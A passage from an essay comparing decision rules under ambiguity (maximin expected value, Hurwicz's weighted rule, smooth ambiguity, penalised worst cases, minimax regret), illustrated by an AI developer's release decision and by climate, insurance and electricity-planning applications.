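| Aggressive | 8.75 | 7.8% | 47.4 |
| Conservative | 8.87 | 2.0% | 37.6 |

The tails differ far more than the averages, as Duffey intended. But the example doesn't show the screen changing a decision, because the conservative policy also has the higher expected utility, and an institution that ignored the tails would have chosen it anyway.

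The results also assume a single set of probabilities. The conservative policy breaks the constraint only if conditions turn adverse at the first step, so its chance of breaking it equals the chance that they turn adverse at any given step. If that chance were 5% instead of 2%, an institution with a limit of 3% would reject the policy instead of approving it. Duffey accepts that the results depend on the simulated scenarios and that the limits are institutional choices. An institution that doubted the 2% could run the screen under each plausible value and use the worst result, as Fadina and colleagues' framework allows.

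### Applying the rule to AI

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the legal scholar Matthew Tokson argues that when a new technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers should choose the option with the best worst-case outcome instead of waiting for better numbers. He considers AI a prime example. Responding to the argument in *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of extinction risk are too uncertain to justify restrictions, he points out that governments already regulate pandemics and climate change without precise probabilities. He also cites a survey in which, by his account, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more.

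Tokson describes plain maximin, but his argument fits maximin expected value better. He requires the risk to be more than trivial, and plain maximin can't include that condition because it ignores probabilities. He also thinks people can estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of its parts: that someone builds AI more capable than humans, that it pursues goals at odds with ours, and that this leads to extinction. Each part has precedents, such as the species that humans have driven extinct. But multiplying imprecise probabilities widens the range in relative terms. If each of the three probabilities lay between 0.2 and 0.6, their product would lie between 0.008 and 0.216, and someone who decides by the worst probability would act on 0.216.

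The rule can favor a limited release over a ban. If the range for θ ended at 0.10, Limited's lowest expected value would be 0.7 and Broad's would be −1, so the developer should choose Limited. This is consistent with Tokson's support for a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models.

Sunstein's objections concern what is lost by removing the worst case. The philosopher John Rawls had defended maximin for situations where people can't rely on probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and the alternatives have outcomes they could hardly accept. Sunstein thinks the second condition seldom holds for regulators. He argues that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. Where precaution would sacrifice almost nothing, he considers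 the advice to take it trivial.

This objection is decisive against plain maximin, which would select Hold however large the benefits were. Maximin expected value does count benefits, although at the least favourable probability, so it can give up large benefits but not unlimited ones. Suppose the benefits of both forms of release were k times as large while a catastrophe stayed at −100. At θ = 0.25, Limited would be worth 5.25k − 12.5 and Broad 7.5k − 25. Under this rule, the developer should make a limited release once k passes about 2.4 and a broad one once it passes about 5.6.

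Precautions can also create dangers. Suppose that holding the system back would let a careless rival take the market, with a probability of catastrophe between 0.01 and 0.2, and that either form of release would keep the rival out. Hold's lowest expected value would then be −20, below Limited's −7.25 and Broad's −17.5, so the rule would select Limited. The rule favours inaction in the original example only because Hold is assumed to be worth 0 there.

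Sunstein also imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spent heavily to remove one, it might have nothing left for ordinary hazards, including some with a 90% chance of happening. The society could compare whole budgets instead of single precautions, since a budget that leaves it exposed to the other hazards also has a bad worst case.

Despite his objections, Sunstein doesn't reject maximin. He recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much the precaution would cost. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when catastrophe is a real possibility and waiting for more information would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples.

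### One distribution can decide everything

In the running example, maximin expected value depends only on the top of the range. Suppose a hundred forecasters all put θ at 0.06 or below, with at least one at 0.06. Broad's lowest expected value is 3.4 and Limited's is 2.82, so under this rule the developer should release broadly. If one more forecaster says 0.25, the developer should hold the system back, even if another hundred then say 0.001. Fadina and colleagues acknowledge that a risk manager might reasonably want a reassuring distribution to lower the measured risk, but their first requirement rules this out.

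Defenders of the rule can reply that implausible distributions don't belong in the set. Gardiner similarly restricts plain maximin to "realistic" outcomes. Sunstein finds this puzzling, because anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must be able to say something about its probability.

That puzzle is less serious for a probability set, because deciding whether a distribution is plausible takes less knowledge than deciding how much weight it deserves. Sometimes the evidence is enough to exclude a distribution. The known contents of Ellsberg's urn, for example, rule out a probability of 0.9 for black. For an AI catastrophe, however, the developer has to choose the cutoff by judgement, and the policy depends on that choice. Cutting off the range at 0.06 leads to Broad, cutting it off at 0.10 leads to Limited, and keeping the whole range leads to Hold. A developer could choose the cutoff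 to get the policy it wanted, so it should fix the standard for exclusion before it looks at the resulting policy.

One alternative to a sharp cutoff is to give some weight to the best case as well as the worst. Another is to keep every distribution but make the less plausible ones count for less. Bariletto and colleagues describe variational preferences, a generalisation of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule from 2006, in which a person adds a penalty c(p) to the expected value under each distribution before taking the minimum:

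V(f) = min over p of [E_p(f) + c(p)].

A distribution with a large penalty determines a policy's score only if the policy does very badly under it. If the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it, the rule is the same as the original. Suppose the penalty is zero for θ up to 0.05 and rises steadily to 10 at 0.25. Broad then scores −7.5, Limited 2.75 and Hold 0, so the developer should make a limited release. The developer should hold the system back if the penalty rises only to 5, and release it broadly if the penalty rises to 25.

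## The view that pessimism should be a matter of degree

Maximin expected value ignores how a policy would perform under the more favourable distributions in the set. A developer that finds this too cautious, but can't defend a single probability, can use one of several rules that let it choose how much caution to apply. Depending on the rule, it does this by setting a weight on the worst case, the curvature of a function, a penalty or a confidence level.

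### A weight on the worst case

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should consider both the best and the worst that an action can bring. Later economists applied his idea to sets of probabilities. A policy's score is then a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values over the probability set C:

V(f) = α × min over p in C of E_p(f) + (1 − α) × max over p in C of E_p(f).

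The pessimism weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the rule matches maximin expected value, and at 0 only the best case counts. In the running example, Broad scores 9.89 − 27.39α, Limited scores 5.947 − 13.197α and Hold scores 0. The developer should therefore release broadly if α is below about 0.278, make a limited release if α is between about 0.278 and 0.451, and hold the system back if α is above about 0.451.

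Those switching points match the ones for a developer that splits its belief between the two ends of the range. Both forms of release do worst at θ = 0.25 and best at θ = 0.001, so a pessimism weight of 0.35 gives the same scores as a firm belief that θ is 0.088. The rule departs from expected value only when different policies do worst under different distributions. This happens in Ellsberg's urn, where a bet on black does worst if there are no black balls and a bet on yellow if there are no yellow ones. Each bet is worth (1 − α) × $66.67, which is less than the $33.33 for red whenever α is above 1/2. Black-or-yellow then also beats red-or-yellow, so the rule fits the typical choices, which no single probability can fit.

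*Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) derives the rule from axioms. It starts with someone who ranks one action above another only if both its lowest and its highest expected values are at least as high. That person couldn't rank any two of the three policies, because whichever has the better best case also has the worse worst case. But someone who has to act needs a complete ranking. If that ranking agrees with the partial one and obeys all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except the preference for hedging, it must order actions by a weighted average of their worst and best cases, with the same α for every decision. The hedging axiom must be dropped because optimists violate it. With α at 0.3, for example, a bet on black is worth $46.67, but a half-and-half mixture of black and yellow is worth only $33.33.

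The legal scholar Daniel Farber brought the rule into environmental law. Conventional risk analysis, Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, complains, leads agencies to disregard dangers that nobody can quantify. He cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which declined to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements for that reason. His remedy, the "α-precautionary principle", requires an official to answer three questions:

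- What is the best outcome plausible enough to be worth considering?
- What is the worst?
- How optimistic or pessimistic should we be in balancing them?

Farber thinks politicians and the public can understand these questions, whereas expert technical analysis tends to hide the value judgements. In one of his examples, one model predicts an expected harm of $1 billion, another predicts $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. Leaving risk aversion aside, an official with an α of 0.5 would treat the harm as $5.5 billion, and one with an α of 0.8 would treat it as $8.2 billion.

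Unlike most versions of the precautionary principle, this one also guards against losing the benefits of the best case. If the best case is roughly neutral, its advice is much the same as simply avoiding losses. If the best case is extremely good, it calls for strong precaution only when α is very high. Farber concludes that governments should be highly precautionary about climate change and less so about nanotechnology. AI could bring a large benefit or a catastrophe, and the advice depends most on α when both are possible.

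The rule is still sensitive to outliers, though less so than maximin expected value. If a hundred forecasters put θ between 0.001 and 0.06 and one more says 0.25, a developer with an α of 0.3 should switch from a broad release to a limited one instead of holding the system back.

### The smooth ambiguity rule

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule in 2005 that takes account of every distribution in the set. The chooser gives each distribution p a weight μ(p) according to how plausible it seems, with the weights adding up to 1. A policy's score is

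V(f) = Σ μ(p) × φ(E_p(f)),

where φ is an increasing curve. If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to expected value under the weighted average of the distributions. If the curve flattens as it rises, a high expected value under one distribution can't fully make up for an equally large shortfall under another, so the score falls when the distributions disagree about a policy.

For example, suppose someone thinks that the 60 unknown balls in Ellsberg's urn are either all black or all yellow, with equal weight on each, and that φ is the square root. A bet on black has an expected value of $66.67 in one case and $0 in the other. The average of the two square roots is 4.08, which is the square root of 16.67, so the person values the bet at $16.67. They value a bet on red at $33.33, its expected value in both cases. Similarly, they value red-or-yellow at about $62 and black-or-yellow at $66.67.

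Heal and Lucchetta (2026), in *Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions*, explain the curve as a change in the weights. When an investor considers a small change to an investment, the effective weight on each distribution is proportional to

μ(p) × φ′(E_p(f)),

where φ′ is the slope of the curve. The slope is steepest where the expected value is low, so the unfavourable distributions gain weight. Heal and Lucchetta prove that this shift goes in the same direction along the whole range of models, from the worst to the best. In the bet on red-or-yellow, the all-black urn is the unfavourable case, and its effective weight rises from 50% to about 63%.

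As the curve bends more sharply, the rule approaches maximin expected value over the distributions with positive weight. With a gentler bend, a forecaster nobody finds credible has little influence, which is an advantage over both maximin and Hurwicz's rule. The smooth rule also separates the chooser's beliefs (μ) from their attitude (φ), so two regulators who disagree can find out whether they differ in their beliefs or their attitudes.

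The drawback is that somebody has to supply μ, which is as hard as choosing weights for an expected value calculation. A defender can reply that the curve is meant to let people use weights they know are rough and still be cautious, but that doesn't help a developer that has no idea whether to spread its weights evenly over θ or over its logarithm.

### Penalties for implausible distributions

Variational preferences, which penalise implausible distributions before taking the worst case, allow any schedule of penalties. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, two economists who adapted ideas from engineering, gave the penalties a definite form. In their multiplier preferences, the chooser starts from a baseline distribution q and measures how far another distribution p departs from it by relative entropy, Σ p log(p/q). This is zero when p equals q and grows as they diverge. The score is

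V(f) = min over p of [E_p(f) + ξ × Σ p log(p/q)],

which works out to

V(f) = −ξ × log Σ q × exp(−f/ξ).

ξ (xi) sets the penalty for departing from the baseline. If it is very high, the chooser trusts the baseline and maximises expected value under it. A low ξ allows even distributions far from the baseline to determine the score.

Suppose the developer's baseline for θ is 0.0158, the geometric mean of the range. The table gives each policy's score at three values of ξ, along with the probability of catastrophe in the distribution that determines Broad's score.

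| ξ | Broad | Limited | Hold | Highest | Implied probability of catastrophe under Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.03 | 3.19 | 0 | Broad | 12.7% |
| 40 | 1.67 | 2.05 | 0 | Limited | 20.1% |
| 30 | −4.14 | −1.00 | 0 | Hold | 38.6% |

The last column helps the developer judge whether it is being too cautious. Few people have an intuition about whether ξ should be 30 or 40. At ξ = 30, the developer evaluates a broad release as though the probability of catastrophe were 38.6%, well above anything the evidence allows. The developer could reasonably reject that value as too pessimistic.

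In *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of check and apply penalised worst cases to a much larger problem. In their model, an imaginary planner decides how much carbon to emit and how much to invest in ordinary capital and in research on clean technology. The planner has 144 climate models, which give different estimates of how much warming a tonne of emissions causes, and starts by weighting them equally. An imaginary adversary then shifts weight towards the models that are worst for the planner, subject to a penalty for each departure from equal weights. This is a version of the smooth rule with an exponential curve. A separate penalty limits how far the adversary can distort other parts of the model, such as the chance that research succeeds.

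Barnett and colleagues find that greater aversion to uncertainty can lead a planner to spend more on research that may not succeed, although extreme aversion reduces spending again. Doubt about success makes the research less attractive, but a successful discovery would end the planner's exposure to uncertain climate damage, and a more averse planner values ending that exposure more. Greater pessimism therefore doesn't always mean doing less of whatever is uncertain. An AI developer might similarly have reason to spend more on safety research with doubtful prospects if success would remove much of the uncertainty about its systems.

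### Confidence that rises with the stakes

Each of these rules needs a probability set or a baseline. The philosopher Richard Bradley thinks decision theorists have paid surprisingly little attention to how large the set should be. His *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (2024) discusses insurers who cover hurricane damage. The standard US database contains only about 300 Atlantic storms, about a third of them major hurricanes, while a Florida commission used 972 models in a 2007 assessment. An insurer that considered every reasonable model would face such a wide range of estimates that it might have to charge more than anyone would pay.

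Bradley proposes a series of nested sets of probability distributions instead of a single set. The smallest contains only the best-supported distributions, and each larger set allows more confidence that the truth lies inside. For example, scientists might have low confidence that the probability of a flood is 0.25, but medium confidence that it is between 0.2 and 0.3. Scientists determine the sets from the quantity and quality of the evidence. The decision-maker determines how much confidence the decision requires, then applies a rule such as maximin expected value to the smallest set that provides it. Bradley follows the decision theorist Brian Hill, who argues that the required confidence should depend on the stakes.

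An insurer deciding how much capital to hold first sets the highest acceptable probability of ruin, κ, and the required confidence, γ. It then takes the smallest set of models that provides confidence γ and holds enough capital to keep the probability of ruin at or below κ under every model in the set. In Bradley's illustration, with κ at 0.2%, an insurer that considers three models needs about $10 million, while a less cautious one that uses only one of them needs $8 million. For the same reason, an insurer should charge more to cover a poorly understood hazard than a well understood one, even if the best estimates of the losses are identical.

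Suppose an AI developer has low confidence that θ is between 0.01 and 0.05, medium confidence that it is between 0.005 and 0.10, and high confidence only that it is between 0.001 and 0.25. Under maximin expected value, the developer should release the system broadly if low confidence is enough, make a limited release if it needs medium confidence, and hold the system back if it needs high confidence. If the developer decides how much confidence the stakes require before it sees these results, it will be less tempted to choose a cutoff that produces the policy it wants.

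But the approach helps least when the stakes are highest. If a possible catastrophe always calls for the highest level of confidence, the developer must use the widest set of probabilities and gets the same answer as before. Bradley's insurers can avoid this problem because more research on hurricanes would narrow their sets. They can also pass some of their risk to a reinsurer or a government, but nobody can take over the risk of a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

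### Pessimism about known probabilities

A person can also be pessimistic when there is no doubt about the probabilities at all. Someone might know that a coin is fair and still feel that it will land the wrong way. Economists describe such people with rank-dependent utility, a theory in which the weight on an outcome depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes. Order the outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The weight on outcome xₖ is

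w(pₖ + … + pₙ) − w(pₖ₊₁ + … + pₙ),

where w is an increasing function with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. The first sum is the probability of doing at least as well as xₖ, and the second is the probability of doing better. If w(t) = t, the weights are the ordinary probabilities. If w is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as t rises, bad outcomes count for more than their probabilities and good ones for less.

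Suppose w(t) = t² and the developer knows that θ is exactly 0.02. A broad release avoids catastrophe with probability 0.98, so that outcome gets a weight of 0.98², or 0.9604. The catastrophe gets the remaining 0.0396, nearly double its probability. Broad's score is therefore 5.64, below its expected value of 7.8.

The difference between the two kinds of pessimism matters when better evidence arrives. If tests established that θ is exactly 0.06, a developer averse only to ambiguity would compare expected values, 3.4 for Broad and 2.82 for Limited, and release broadly. A developer with the weighting function t² would score Broad at −2.80 and Limited at −0.26, and would still hold the system back. Research that narrows the range can therefore change the first developer's decision, but the second would change its decision only if research showed that the danger is small.

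Gumen, Ok and Savochkin (2014), in *Decision-Making under Subjective Risk*, argue that both attitudes may nevertheless have a common source. In their theory, a person knows the stated odds of a lottery but treats them as information about an uncertain situation, and may still feel lucky or unlucky. They prove that if this person is neutral towards ambiguity and prefers actions that do better in every state, the person uses the stated probabilities without distortion and maximises expected utility. Distorted probabilities must therefore come from some attitude to ambiguity. Their general definition of pessimism is based on a preference for hedging. For rank-dependent utility, it matches the usual definition, under which a person is pessimistic if and only if w is convex.

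The theorem assumes that people treat lotteries as uncertain situations in this way. Gumen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why anyone distorts probabilities. Despite the theorem, the two attitudes can still lead a developer to different policies once θ is known.

### Is the degree of pessimism arbitrary?

Critics can object that the evidence does not determine α, the curvature of φ, the penalty ξ or the required confidence. In the running example, weights of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.5 on the worst case lead to three different policies, so a developer could report whichever α supports the release it had already planned.

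The rival views face the same problem. Someone who uses a single probability has to justify picking it from the range, and someone who uses maximin expected value has to justify what amounts to fixing α at 1. The choice of α can also be equivalent to the choice of a probability set. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) show this for an experiment that resembles Ellsberg's urn. One person might consider every possible mix of the two unknown colours and use an α of 3/4. Another might consider only mixes that give each colour a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, and use an α of 1. They would make identical choices, so no amount of data on those choices could distinguish them.

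The same is true of the three AI policies. A developer that applies an α of 0.3 to the whole range from 0.001 to 0.25 gives every policy the same score as a developer that applies maximin expected value to a range that ends at about 0.076. If two developers disagree about what to do, they may be unable to tell whether they differ in pessimism or in their view of the evidence. This weakens the complaint that α is uniquely arbitrary, because anyone who cuts off implausible distributions makes an equivalent choice. It also weakens Farber's claim that α lets officials see the value judgement on its own, because they can choose a sensible α only if they know how wide a range the experts have used.

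The smooth rule has a similar problem. Its predictions depend jointly on people's utility, weights and curve, none of which an observer sees directly. For that reason, Dembo and colleagues didn't test the rule.

### What people and language models choose

Choice experiments can at least measure how pessimistic people are. Dembo and colleagues analysed data that David Ahn and other economists had collected from 154 people. Each person made 50 decisions about how to divide a budget among three accounts. The computer would draw one of three states, and only the matching account would pay. Participants knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two. The prices of the accounts varied between decisions. Someone who dislikes ambiguity can avoid it by putting equal amounts in the two accounts with unknown odds, even when one is cheaper.

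Hardly anyone's choices fit any theory perfectly, so Dembo and colleagues scored how close each person came. A score of 0.9 means that shrinking the budgets by 10% would remove every conflict between the choices and the theory.

| Theory | People who score above 0.85 | People who score above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 53.9% | 28.6% |
| Equal probabilities without expected utility | 66.2% | 44.8% |
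| Weighted worst and best cases | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Upper limit for all theories with a set of probabilities | 83.1% | 68.2% |

Theories that allow more behaviour always fit at least as well, so part of the improvement down the table is automatic. To check how much of it was automatic, Dembo and colleagues simulated people who treated the three states as equally likely but made random errors. Allowing a set of probabilities improved the fit much less for the simulated people than for the real participants, which suggests that many real participants responded to ambiguity.

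They didn't respond strongly, however. The best-fitting α was typically just above 1/2, the value at which the rule coincides with expected utility in this symmetric design. Few people had an α below 0.45, and nearly all had one below 0.65. Values near 1, which correspond to maximin over every possible proportion, fitted badly on average. Hurwicz's rule described 42.9% of people better than the alternative, a theory that treats the three states as equally likely but drops expected utility, a class that includes rank-dependent pessimism. The alternative was better for 44.8%, and the two tied for the rest.

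Small language models show a more uniform pattern. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families a choice between two urns. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Drawing a red ball won the same prize from either urn. Most of the models chose the urn with the known mix nearly every time. One version of Olmo 3 mostly followed the order in which the options appeared, which made it seem neutral at first.

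Tak and colleagues' design can't measure how strong this aversion is, though they describe it as far stronger than is typical in humans. Because the prizes were equal, a model could choose the known urn every time without giving up anything. The researchers also had the models always produce their most likely next word, which can turn a slight preference into a nearly constant choice. A better test would raise the prize for the unknown urn until the model switched. The results show that the preference is easy to change. When the researchers altered the internal activations of one Qwen3 model to induce sadness, it chose the known urn less often, but when they asked it to act sad, it chose that urn more often. This is a reason to be cautious about using such models to advise on decisions under ambiguity.

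### Should observed attitudes bind a public decision?

A regulator acts on behalf of the public, so there is a democratic case for using people's own attitudes toward ambiguity. Governments already use people's observed trade-offs between money and safety to value reductions in the risk of death. If most people dislike ambiguity, perhaps the regulator should too. In the running example, directly applying an α just above 1/2 would lead the developer to hold the system back.

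But the number doesn't apply here. In the experiment, an α of 1/2 is neutral because nothing distinguishes the two uncertain states. The range for θ has no such symmetry, and an α of 1/2 has the same effect as being sure that θ is 0.1255. That looks pessimistic to someone whose best estimate is the geometric mean, 0.0158, for whom the neutral α would be about 0.06. The participants were also choosing for themselves, over modest sums, and they varied so much that an average would misrepresent many of them. Even a precise measure of how people choose wouldn't settle how a government should choose when the losses fall on everyone.

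Barnett and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't impose a degree of aversion on society. They calculate the best policy at several degrees and report the implied probabilities to help people judge which degrees are plausible. An analyst who did this for the AI example could tell a regulator that a broad release makes sense only if α is below 0.278, which means treating θ as below 0.070. The regulator could then ask whether the evidence justifies that much optimism.

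Someone still has to choose the degree of pessimism, α, and a company that chooses after seeing the results can pick the value that suits it. Farber suggests that an oversight agency, such as the White House's Office of Management and Budget, could provide a benchmark for α. If the agency set that benchmark, and the standard for which probabilities belong in the range, before any particular release came up for approval, a developer would have much less room to adjust either one to justify the policy it wanted.

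## The view that the largest regret should be minimised

Maximin expected value and its milder variants score each policy by its own expected values. A developer could instead ask how far each policy might fall short of the best alternative. If θ is 0.001, holding the system back forgoes 9.89 units of expected welfare from a broad release. That loss doesn't affect Hold's score under maximin expected value, which is still 0.

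Savage suggested counting such losses in 1951, three years before he published his axioms for expected utility. He was reviewing Wald's book, and according to Dominitz and Manski he objected to the pessimism of considering only the worst case. The regret of a policy f at a given θ is the gap between its expected value and that of the best available policy at the same θ:

R_θ(f) = max over g of E_θ(g) − E_θ(f).

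The minimax regret rule selects the policy whose largest regret over the probability set is smallest. In the running example, it selects the limited release.

| Policy | Regret at θ = 0.001 | Regret at θ = 0.25 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Limited | 3.943 | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| Hold | 9.89 | 0 | 9.89 |

The table leaves out the values of θ between the two ends, but none of them can produce a larger regret. Each policy's expected value is a straight line when plotted against θ, so the best available value follows whichever of the three lines is highest. That path falls steeply, then gently, then runs flat, like the left side of a bowl. A policy's regret is the height of this path minus the height of the policy's own line. Plotted against θ, it is also a bowl-shaped curve, so it is always highest at one of the ends.

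Both ends of the range therefore affect the choice. With the low end at 0.001, the developer should release broadly if the high end is below about 0.127, make a limited release if it is between 0.127 and 0.300, and hold the system back if it is higher. Under maximin expected value, the switching points are 0.070 and 0.113. If the range instead ran from 0.03 to 0.25, Hold would forgo at most 6.7 and would beat Limited.

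### Lost benefits and harms

The rule's supporters like that it applies the same standard to both possible mistakes, releasing a dangerous system and withholding a safe one. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, contrasts it with the statistical tests used in medical research to compare an established treatment with a new one. The usual test limits the probability of wrongly adopting the new treatment, but not the probability of wrongly rejecting it. It also doesn't account for how much patients would lose in either case. Regret is calculated by multiplying the probability of each mistake by the welfare it costs, whichever treatment is better.

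Suppose treatment A saves between 50% and 60% of patients and treatment B saves between 30% and 90%. Maximin selects A because its worst case is better. But choosing A could lower survival by up to 40 percentage points, if A saves 50% and B would have saved 90%, while choosing B could lower it by at most 30. Minimax regret therefore selects B. If a planner can split the patients, Manski's formula assigns B to 40/(40 + 30), or about 57%, of them and A to the rest, which limits the damage from either mistake. The formula assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's, so it doesn't carry over directly to an AI catastrophe, which could also harm people who never had access to the system.

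In the AI example, Broad's regret of 17.5 is expected harm, and Hold's regret of 9.89 is benefit that people never receive. The rule compares the two numbers directly. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to help would have to adjust the values beforehand, for instance by scoring a catastrophe below −100.

*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) concedes that regret has no obvious concrete meaning and suggests reading the largest regret as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay. On that reading, a developer that chose Limited would owe society at most 7.25.

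Minimising the largest regret also keeps a disaster that nobody can avert from determining the choice. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, point out that if every option does terribly in one scenario, a worst-case rule picks whichever does slightly less badly there. Suppose the developer adds the possibility that a rival will cause a catastrophe whatever the developer does, and that in this case Broad is worth −99, Limited −99.5 and Hold −100. Maximin expected value would now select Broad because it is half a unit better than Limited in that scenario. The regrets in the new scenario are only 0, 0.5 and 1, so minimax regret still selects Limited.

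### Superintelligence and missing data

Dominitz and Manski use the same theory to examine artificial superintelligence, AI that would far outperform humans across a vast range of tasks. They ask whether such an AI would make better decisions when important data are missing and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

One of Dominitz and Manski's examples is a US election poll from May 2024. Among the respondents, 54.4% supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people sampled responded. Without any assumption about the others, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. A larger poll with the same response rate would leave the range just as wide. Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that people who don't respond have the same preferences as similar people who do, which Dominitz and Manski don't find credible. They prefer weaker assumptions that narrow the range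 without reducing it to a single figure. For example, if support among nonrespondents was within 5 percentage points of support among respondents, Trump's total support was between about 49.5% and 59.3%.

Dominitz and Manski find that machine-learning researchers generally make the same kind of assumption as pollsters to fill gaps in data. They conclude that AI of the current type won't beat humans at this problem, although they don't rule out that a different type might. Their evidence is indirect, because they examine published methods for handling incomplete datasets but don't test whether a current AI system could propose weaker assumptions when asked to analyse such a poll.

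Dominitz and Manski's account of missing data also applies to θ. A developer that holds a system back never observes what a broad release would have done, however many systems it holds back. They recommend using only assumptions that one can defend and accepting the range that results. The developer may discard a policy that could be the best one if the range is too narrow, or keep one that it should have discarded if the range is too wide.

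They don't say which rule to apply to the range. In earlier work they argued for minimax regret because it limits how far a decision can fall short of the best one, but here they treat expected value, maximin and minimax regret as equally reasonable. They also don't rank ways of deploying AI.

### Large-scale applications

Climate researchers have applied the rule to a problem with far more policies and possibilities than the AI example. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 models of the world economy and climate. They did this by combining five projections of population, economic growth and emissions with two climate models, two models of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming. For each of the 100 models, they calculated the path of emissions cuts that would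 maximise expected welfare if that model were true. They then calculated the regret of each path in each model, for 10,000 pairs in total.

The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches zero emissions by 2050. Its peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C, while some of the 10,000 pairs reach 5°C. It cuts emissions quickly because emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon causes four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and up to fifteen times as much in the worst cases. The highest regrets come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

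Rennels and colleagues also calculated the path that maximises expected welfare when all 100 models are equally likely. It reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later than the path that minimises the largest regret, a difference they attribute to aversion to regret. But when they selected the path with the lowest average regret instead, it too reached zero emissions in 2050. As Anderson and Zachary show, minimising average regret is the same as minimising average cost, because the best attainable result in each scenario doesn't depend on what the planner chooses. So equal weights also favour zero emissions by 2050 when the choice is limited to the 100 candidate paths. The slower path came from a separate calculation without that limit. The gap therefore seems to reflect which paths they compared more than aversion to regret.

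Britain's electricity system operator uses the rule, under the name "Least-Worst Regret", to decide how much generating capacity to secure. Anderson and Zachary re-examined its 2015 analysis, which covered 19 scenarios. The two most extreme scenarios determined the answer, 47.8 gigawatts, and the other 17 could have changed considerably without affecting it. The operator still uses the rule, but the government-appointed Panel of Technical Experts (2026) reports that it has added a risk premium to the result since 2025. It now tests fewer scenarios, and without the premium its recommendation would not provide the same reliability as before. Planners can use minimax regret without assigning probabilities, but they must still decide which extreme scenarios to include.

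### Options that nobody chooses

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones, even if nobody chooses the new option. Suppose the developer could also hold the system back and run an expensive programme to defend society against similar systems. The programme is worth −5 at θ = 0.001, where there is little to defend against, and +5 at θ = 0.25.

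| Policy | Regret at θ = 0.001 | Regret at θ = 0.25 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Limited | 3.943 | 12.25 | 12.25 |
| Hold | 9.89 | 5 | 9.89 |
| Defensive programme | 14.89 | 0 | 14.89 |

The developer should now hold the system back instead of making a limited release, even though it doesn't run the programme and the programme's availability hasn't changed how Limited or Hold would affect anyone.

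The original result has the same weakness. If the developer could choose only between Limited and Hold, the largest regret would be 7.25 for Limited and 5.947 for Hold, so Hold would win. Limited wins the three-way comparison only because including Broad, which the developer rejects, raises Hold's largest regret above Limited's.

Hurwicz and another economist, Kenneth Arrow, proposed an axiom that forbids such reversals. If someone removes options from a list but keeps at least one they would have chosen, they should choose exactly those of their original choices that remain. Minimax regret violates this axiom, which *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) considers a convincing reason to reject the rule. The paper adds that if choices satisfy this axiom, three others and some technical conditions, they can depend only on each option's best and worst results, as under Hurwicz's rule.

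The reversals also allow manipulation. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best in some scenario, somebody can make it the minimax regret choice by adding a suitable decoy. A developer that wanted a broad release could propose an even riskier one without safeguards, worth 28 at θ = 0.001 and −20 at θ = 0.25. The largest regrets would then be 18.11 for Broad, 22.05 for Limited, 28 for Hold and 20 for the decoy, so Broad would win. Planners who choose among competing firms' projects face a similar danger. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, the planner approves projects X and Y if those are the only proposals, but approves only Y if somebody also proposes Z.

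Changing how the regrets are combined provably can't solve the problem without turning the rule back into expected value. Improving a third option in one scenario can raise the regrets of the other two by the same amount in that scenario. If this improvement must never change the order of those two, their order can depend only on the differences between their regrets. The score then has to be a weighted sum of the regrets, with weights that work as probabilities.

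Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring each option against the median option instead of the best, which makes extreme decoys less effective. In the AI example, however, this version also selects Limited from the original three policies and Hold once the defensive programme is available.

### Stoye's axioms and the defenders' reply

Defenders reply that regret is meant to depend on which options were available. At θ = 0.25, a limited release falls 7.25 short if the best alternative was to do nothing, and 12.25 short if the developer could have run an effective defence. They argue that a developer that passed up the defence is more to blame. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses the reversals in ranking that new options can cause to identify ambiguity in people's choices. Someone who minimises expected regret under a single probability also maximises expected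 value, so a new option never changes how they rank the others.

This defends the rule better as a standard of accountability than as a guide to welfare. Limited and Hold both leave the defensive programme unused, so a regulator who cares only about consequences has no evident reason to switch between them when the programme becomes possible.

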